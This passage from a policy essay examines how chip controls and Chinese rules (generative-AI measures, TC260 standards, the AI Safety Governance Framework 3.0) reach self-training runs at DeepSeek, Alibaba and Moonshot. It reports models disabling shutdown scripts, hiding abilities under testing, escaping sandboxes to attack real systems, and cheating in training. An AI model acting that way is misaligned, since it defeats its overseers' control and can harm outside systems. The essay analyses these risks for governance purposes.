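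DeepSeek's example concerns running a finished model, which is easier than training one, but self-training also involves a great deal of running models. When a model writes training text, judges answers or attempts practice tasks, it does the same kind of computing as when it serves customers. A developer could in principle generate its rollouts on Huawei chips and save its Nvidia chips for updating the weights. The sandboxes for those rollouts don't need restricted chips. As more of the work moves from base training to generating attempts, controls aimed at the best training chips may become less effective, though the total number of chips still limits how many attempts a developer can make.

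### How strong the levers are

People who think the gap defeats national rules can point to the progress and misuse of Chinese models. The German broadcaster DW says these models have gone from as much as five years behind American ones to a few months behind, despite the chip curbs. Anyone can download them, including people who ignore the law. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions using a Chinese open-source program running on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. Neither a European data summary nor a ban in American federal offices would have protected those banks. And if strict rules bind only Western developers, companies outside those rules could take the lead in automated training.

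The opposing case rests mostly on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, but the production estimates support its argument. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argues that much of the alarm over K3 was unwarranted. It also notes that three more bills on chip exports to China were reportedly headed for inclusion in the Senate's defence bill.

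Chinese developers could still rent foreign chips while making their progress up to 2026, so that progress is weaker evidence against chip controls than it looks. The November rule is the first real test of what happens when renting those chips becomes difficult. If Moonshot's next major model still comes out on its old schedule, sceptics of the controls will have a much better argument.

Governments can also use access to their markets as leverage. Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max shows that it wants large companies to pay for the model, and companies like Siemens need to know that a model is legal. That gives Alibaba a reason to document its training, appoint a representative and let the AI Office test the finished model. These steps would give outsiders more information about self-training than they have now. DeepSeek has less incentive to take them because it gives V4.1-Flash away with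 almost no conditions.

How much the gap matters therefore depends on what a government fears. If it fears unsafe models in its own hospitals and banks, it can test the models, restrict the companies that host them and set rules for buyers, which will cover most law-abiding users. If it fears that Chinese developers will overtake American ones, chip controls can delay them by months. If it fears that a model running its own experiments in Hangzhou will do something its developers can't undo, none of these measures would warn it or let it intervene, and only the company or the Chinese authorities could stop the run.

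## What Chinese regulators require

The Chinese authorities can stop a company in Hangzhou or Beijing. In November 2020 they halted the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Five months later they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. It is less clear whether any Chinese rule requires a developer to limit a training run like Alibaba's 33 rounds, or even to report it.

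China still had no national law devoted to AI in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (覃, 2026). The government plans to speed up work on a comprehensive one. For now, several narrower rules apply.

| Instrument | Binding? | Would it cover an internal automated training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes | Not the run itself, but the training data once the public can use the model |
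| Training-data standards (2024 and 2025) | Voluntary in form, but regulators rely on them | As above |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Yes | No |
| Science ethics review (2023) | Yes | Probably, though without special rules for self-improvement |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Yes | Only through general network-security duties |
| Guidelines on agents (2026) | Guidance | Arguably, if the model acts as an agent |
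| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | No | Yes, as advice to developers |

### Services offered to the public

China's main rules on chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023, according to the law firm White & Case. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use such technology without offering it to the public there.

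An earlier draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the public. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* notes that the final version dropped "develops" and covers only those who serve the public directly. Even the draft tied development to a public service, so it might not have covered a purely internal experiment either.

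DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all run public chatbots in China, so the Measures apply to them as providers. A provider must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and take steps to make its training data more accurate and varied. Regulators can ask it to explain where the data came from, how much there is and how its algorithms work. If a model writes training exercises during an internal experiment, the Measures don't apply until the developer uses those exercises to train a model that it offers to the public.

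If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file the algorithm with the CAC. Regulators treat general chatbots as such services. They can use the filing to block a product, but most of the training has been done by then.

### What the filing tests look for

The practical details come from the standards committee TC260, which published basic safety requirements for generative AI services in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but a company that ignores it will struggle to pass the assessment.

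Under the 2024 document, a developer must sample each source before collecting data from it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful. People must then check at least 4,000 random items from the training data, and at least 96 percent of those must pass. Software must also check at least a tenth of the data.

These checks can catch a website full of banned material, but they are poorly suited to finding mistakes in model-written data. If one synthetic exercise in 10,000 had a particular fault, a sample of 4,000 would include one only about a third of the time. The reviewers would also have to recognise the fault, and they are mainly looking for 31 kinds of risk, such as content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringements of people's rights.

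The 2024 document tells providers to be careful with AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. But it sets no test for these abilities and doesn't explain what providers should do if they find them.

### Labels, networks and research ethics

Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content in many settings and hidden labels in its file metadata. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports sanctions against apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. The rules concern content that reaches the public, so Alibaba doesn't have to label exercises that one Qwen model writes for another. The labels may help developers filter model-written material out of web data, though a hidden label is lost when someone copies only the text.

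Rules on human-like AI services followed on 15 July 2026. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba told users Qwen's personalised agents would close on the same day. One observer interviewed for the article thought weak commercial prospects also played a part. The rules concerned a product that people used, which is very different from a model running experiments for Alibaba's own engineers.

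The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first of China's national cybersecurity statutes to mention AI directly. Its new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives regulators a basis for further rules but places no specific duty on developers. The law's general duties still apply, and separate rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours. Companies could have to report an agent that broke out of a training sandbox and attacked another company's systems, but probably not one that spoiled ten rounds of experiments inside Alibaba.

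China's measures on ethics review apply more directly to the research itself. Since December 2023, organisations doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas have had to set up review committees. Some projects, including the development of models that can mobilise public opinion, also need a second review by outside experts. A flagship chatbot could well need this second review. The committee could ask who supervises a model that designs its own experiments, but the measures don't require it to. The first review usually takes place inside the company.

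In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Alibaba's claim of "zero participation" by humans seems to conflict with users keeping the final say. Its engineers could have kept that power without using it in any of the 33 rounds, but Alibaba hasn't said whether they kept it.

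### Official texts on loss of control

Chinese officials have been writing about AI escaping human control since at least 2024. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, released that September, said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Version 2.0, released a year later, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. The Straits Times reports that it also made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted by China Daily (2025), called the change a "major leap" in the thinking behind the framework.

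The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that AI now shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Version 2.0 treated this danger mainly as something in the future.

The new framework also describes models that have disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and others that have hidden their abilities on finding that they were being tested. Some broke out of isolated environments and attacked real systems to improve their test scores, which closely resembles the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face. Self-training could reward such behaviour if the developer's checks miss it. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both reported agents cheating in training.

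TC260 covers synthetic data separately, warning that poor quality control, or repeatedly mixing unscreened synthetic data into training sets, can make models lose rare information and accumulate errors. This is essentially the model collapse that Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated. The framework also has a chapter of safety advice for model developers, so it covers more than the Interim Measures do.

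Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework is still only advice. TC260 wrote it under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed on state television in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that it isn't mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. This could matter a lot in China, where companies depend on regulators' goodwill. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as a roadmap for standards, so some of the advice may later become more binding.

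The testing needed to enforce such advice is still incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Another expert there describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. The Straits Times notes that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

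The most direct Chinese proposal on self-improvement comes from the press, in an Economic Observer article that Huxiu republished in July 2026. The article suggests five levels of regulation. A system that optimises towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. One that proposes its own hypotheses would also need limits on its resources and compulsory outside testing. If a system did most of the research, its developer would need a special licence and continuous audits. The article also proposes banning unsupervised development of fully self-improving AI.

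By Alibaba's account, Qwen3.8-Max would fall on the third or fourth level. The article also recommends that no single system propose changes, make them and judge the results. This would affect methods that are already widely used, including DeepSeek-V4's scoring of its own attempts.

The political language became stronger in November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites Matt Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

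### The developers' own precautions

Alibaba and DeepSeek were among 17 companies that signed safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance of China in December 2024. The signatories promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and study the risks of advanced AI. The commitments are voluntary and don't specify a level of ability at which a company must stop training.

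Published evaluations mostly cover what a finished model tells its users. In the supplement to the Nature paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's safety without filters as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and higher with the filters on DeepSeek's online service. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a family of small models that classify requests and answers by risk, and others can use them to build their own filters.

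DeepSeek has also called the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy", in a recent paper co-written by Liang Wenfeng (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3 showed such behaviour in August, when it bypassed a testing sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute.

Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from parts of K3.1 Pro's training, which is more unusual because it changed what the model learned. The cuts included some reinforcement learning environments but not general programming tasks.

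K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and a comparable version without the restrictions scored 90.5 percent, according to China Daily. The restrictions therefore doubled the failure rate, but the model still succeeded on most of the test. Much of its ability to attack software presumably comes from its general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5, but Moonshot's reported results don't include the unrestricted version's score.

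Removing the data should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a user can't prompt the model to use knowledge it lacks. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the missing material back in. TC260 acknowledges in its framework that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers can't update every copy.

Moonshot's comparison is still useful because it measures the effect of one deliberate choice on the model and shows that a developer can hold back an ability through its control over training data. No Chinese rule discussed here specifically required Moonshot to do this, and Moonshot could drop the restriction in the next version.

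### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping has made human control central to China's public position on AI. He told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July that AI should always remain under human control, and repeated this at the White House on 24 September. Donald Trump resisted curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

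Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. The most specific claim came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the leaders agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

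*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. An officer is involved in a decision whether they approve a system's recommendation after two seconds or spend an hour checking the evidence. Even a detailed military agreement would not cover civilian training runs.

The governments also disagree about who should write any international rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global AI regulation in November while Xi called for cooperation on safety. China is building its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). TC260's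 framework names the organisation as a platform for coordinating rules and standards.

For now, the safety channel is the most practical of these steps, but Thorbecke doubts that it will be enough. Beijing declined a call on an existing military crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, and a channel for reporting incidents helps only after something has gone wrong. Thorbecke would prefer that companies and researchers exchange safety information directly. That might reveal details of a run like Alibaba's, which would give neither government an incident to report if it went to plan.
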